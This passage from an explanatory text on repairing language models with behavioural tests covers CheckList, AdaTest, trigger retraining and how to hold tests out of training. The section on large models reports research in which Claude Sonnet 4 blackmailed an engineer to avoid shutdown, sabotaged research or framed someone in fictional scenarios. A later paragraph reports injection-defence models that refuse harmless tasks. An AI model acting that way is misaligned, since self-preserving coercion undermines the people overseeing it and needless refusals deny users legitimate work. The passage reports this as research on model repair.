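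Training on one function can damage performance on a closely related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are different questions, even though the templates are nearly identical. A model trained on only one kind of pair can learn to give every pair of this form the same label, and so get the other kind wrong.

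Some models passed the tests without doing the task. After training only on invariance and directional tests, one sentiment model gave almost all texts from the same source the same label. It classified 95% of SST-2's film reviews as negative, though only 47% were, and 0.3% of CheckList's labelled sentences as negative, though 43% were. Some reading comprehension models answered with the first word of the paragraph, or with a full stop, whenever the paragraph looked like one from SQuAD, but still got nearly all of CheckList's short template questions right. The model that scored 3.8% on SQuAD must have passed about 90% of the suite, judging by its combined score of 7.3%.

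Luz de Araujo and Roth tried seven techniques meant to help models generalise, and none was best on every task. They advise against training on behavioural tests for now.

### Repair, then test again

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, are more optimistic, on the condition that testing continues after the repair. Their tool, AdaTest, splits the work between a language model, which can write many tests quickly, and a person, who can tell which ones are valid:

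1. The user chooses a topic, such as neutral statements about immigration, and starts with a few tests.
2. GPT-3 sees about seven of these and writes more like them, typically 25 to 150 at a time.
3. The program runs the new tests on the target model and ranks them by how badly it fails.
4. The user reads the top few, rejects any with a wrong expectation and sorts the others into topics. The accepted tests go into the next prompt for GPT-3.
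5. Once there are enough failures, the developer fine-tunes the model on them and goes back to the first step.

Because the tests a user accepts shape the next suggestions, the search can start from sentences that the model handles correctly. One user began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment service gave a 0% probability of being positive. The user then accepted suggestions about pizza (28%) and Thai escargot (60%), followed by "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (94%).

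In one study, ten people who knew machine learning and NLP had eight minutes per task to find failures in this service or in GPT-2. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people, who had no technical training, looked for harmless political statements that Perspective, the moderation tool, would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a page that showed the model's prediction as they typed. They always used that page before AdaTest, so practice may explain some of the difference, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

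The repair experiments show why a model should be tested again after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on neutral statements about immigration, a RoBERTa model began to label strongly negative ones, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral too. In another case, a model that was taught that becoming "more patient" means the same as becoming "less irritable" then also treated "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. Both times, the model had learned a rule that was too broad, and another round of testing exposed it.

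Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this cycle with a single round of training on 50 CheckList examples per topic. AdaTest used about as many examples, 42 per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment, collected over roughly three or four rounds. They mixed each set of examples with an equal amount of original training data. The table gives percentage accuracy after repairs on six topics for each task.

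| Test set | Before repair | CheckList examples | AdaTest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, held-out questions | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS, question pairs that share most words | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Film reviews, held-out | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent, harder sentiment examples | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Training on the CheckList examples made the model much worse on PAWS but barely changed its held-out accuracy, so a developer who checked only held-out accuracy would have missed the damage. It also often made the model fail topics in the CheckList suite that it had passed before, which training with AdaTest rarely did. AdaTest's advantage could come partly from more varied sentences, but models trained only on its first round also tended to start failing other topics, which suggests that the repeated testing made a difference. Even after the AdaTest repair, PAWS accuracy was not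 much better than random guessing.

A company team got similar results with a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList and added training examples written with GPT-3, raising F1 on two new datasets from 51.4% and 54.4% to about 66% on both. Roughly three hours of repairs with AdaTest raised F1 to about 77%. Early repairs again caused new errors. Once the model had learned that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it also flagged "the event will be attended by the dean".

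### Retraining on triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues automated the whole cycle for universal triggers. In each round, their program searched for new triggers against the current sentiment model, added them to the start of training reviews and retrained the model. The 100 rounds took about two hours.

Retraining raised the model's accuracy on negative reviews under a trigger attack from 3.0% to 48.8%. Accuracy without a trigger also rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. This was the best of three versions. The other two, which kept the original reviews in the training data, reached only 32.9% under attack.

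The program generated new triggers against each retrained model, so the model didn't improve only by memorising old ones. But it still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong, and accuracy fluctuated considerably from round to round. The new triggers also all came from the same search method, and the researchers didn't try other kinds, such as the fluent phrases of Song and colleagues. The researchers conclude that the weakness lay in the dataset, not the model. That conclusion is too strong by the standard of Liu, Schwartz and Smith, because a large part of the gap remained.

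### Do the older findings hold for large models?

The most direct evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers tried to repair a failure of Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time across these three tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on responses that resisted the temptation to misbehave. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice.

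| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test nearly eliminated the failure on the test, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Luz de Araujo and Roth found the same pattern with BERT, a far less capable model, where the behaviour at stake was less serious. The advice dataset achieved the same improvement on the test with a small fraction of the data, and did better on a broader assessment. Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike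 its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the responses mattered as much as their subject. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to 19%. These are a company's experiments on its own models, and they don't establish why the advice worked so well.

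In studies of smaller models, targeted data helped most with cases like the training examples. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, fine-tuned two models on failures found by an automated search. Accuracy on error-prone questions rose as examples were added, up to 150 to 200, then fell slightly, while scores on general benchmarks stayed stable. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, searched two models with 8 billion parameters for units whose suppression corrected errors, and retrained only those units, about 1.4% of the ones considered. Accuracy on the mathematics questions chosen for repair rose from 6.0% to 75.5%. It rose from 80% to 91% on GSM8K, the source of those questions, but only from 75% to 78% on another set, MATH-500. The models kept 99.4% of their average performance on eight other benchmarks.

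Losses on the original task look less severe than in 2019, at least in these experiments. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), models trained on mathematics problems with difficult distractions did best on problems both with and without distractions. BiDAF, by contrast, got worse at ordinary questions after training on distracting sentences.

Training can still introduce new faults. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to resist instructions that attackers hide in text. Some had learned to treat a request's position in the prompt as a sign of an attack. They refused or failed harmless tasks that came late in the prompt, although the original models had solved them.

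Distinguishing a gap in the data from a limit of the model also remains useful. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) sorts failures in mathematics by whether the model could carry out the necessary step after finding it. Ordinary fine-tuning repaired 20.4% of the failures where the model hadn't found the step but could carry it out, and 6.8% of those where it hadn't found the step and couldn't carry it out. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports that more fine-tuning examples couldn't fix the errors a small model made because it lacked knowledge.

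Adding ordinary text at an earlier stage of training may correct a wider range of failures than fine-tuning on the tests. For *Where RL Breaks* (2026), researchers identified short phrases after which small models tended to go wrong, collected 35 million tokens of related pretraining text, and repeated the later training. Accuracy also rose on failure phrases they hadn't used to collect the text, from 18.2% to 36.6% in one setting but only from 25.7% to 29.2% in another.

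### Which tests to keep out of training

A random split of the test cases isn't enough, because sentences from the same template would end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose the airline's team has ten templates for negation. It could train on sentences from six and keep the other four for testing, including one with an unusual construction such as "but it wasn't". It should also hold back all the tests for at least one other capability, such as the order of events, to see whether the repair helped or harmed anything unrelated.

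After each repair, the team needs to run the original test set, the held-back tests and the tests that the model passed before. It also needs new tests for overcorrection. If the model has just learned that "The food is not poor" isn't negative, the team should check that the model still classifies "The food is not good" as negative. AdaTest is useful because replacing its tests takes much less work than replacing hand-written ones.

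Developers who keep tests out of training give up data that might fix known failures. Kutasov and colleagues think that training on the test is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They advise against it when the test is a sample of a much broader problem, because the training can remove the visible symptom and leave developers unable to notice the rest.
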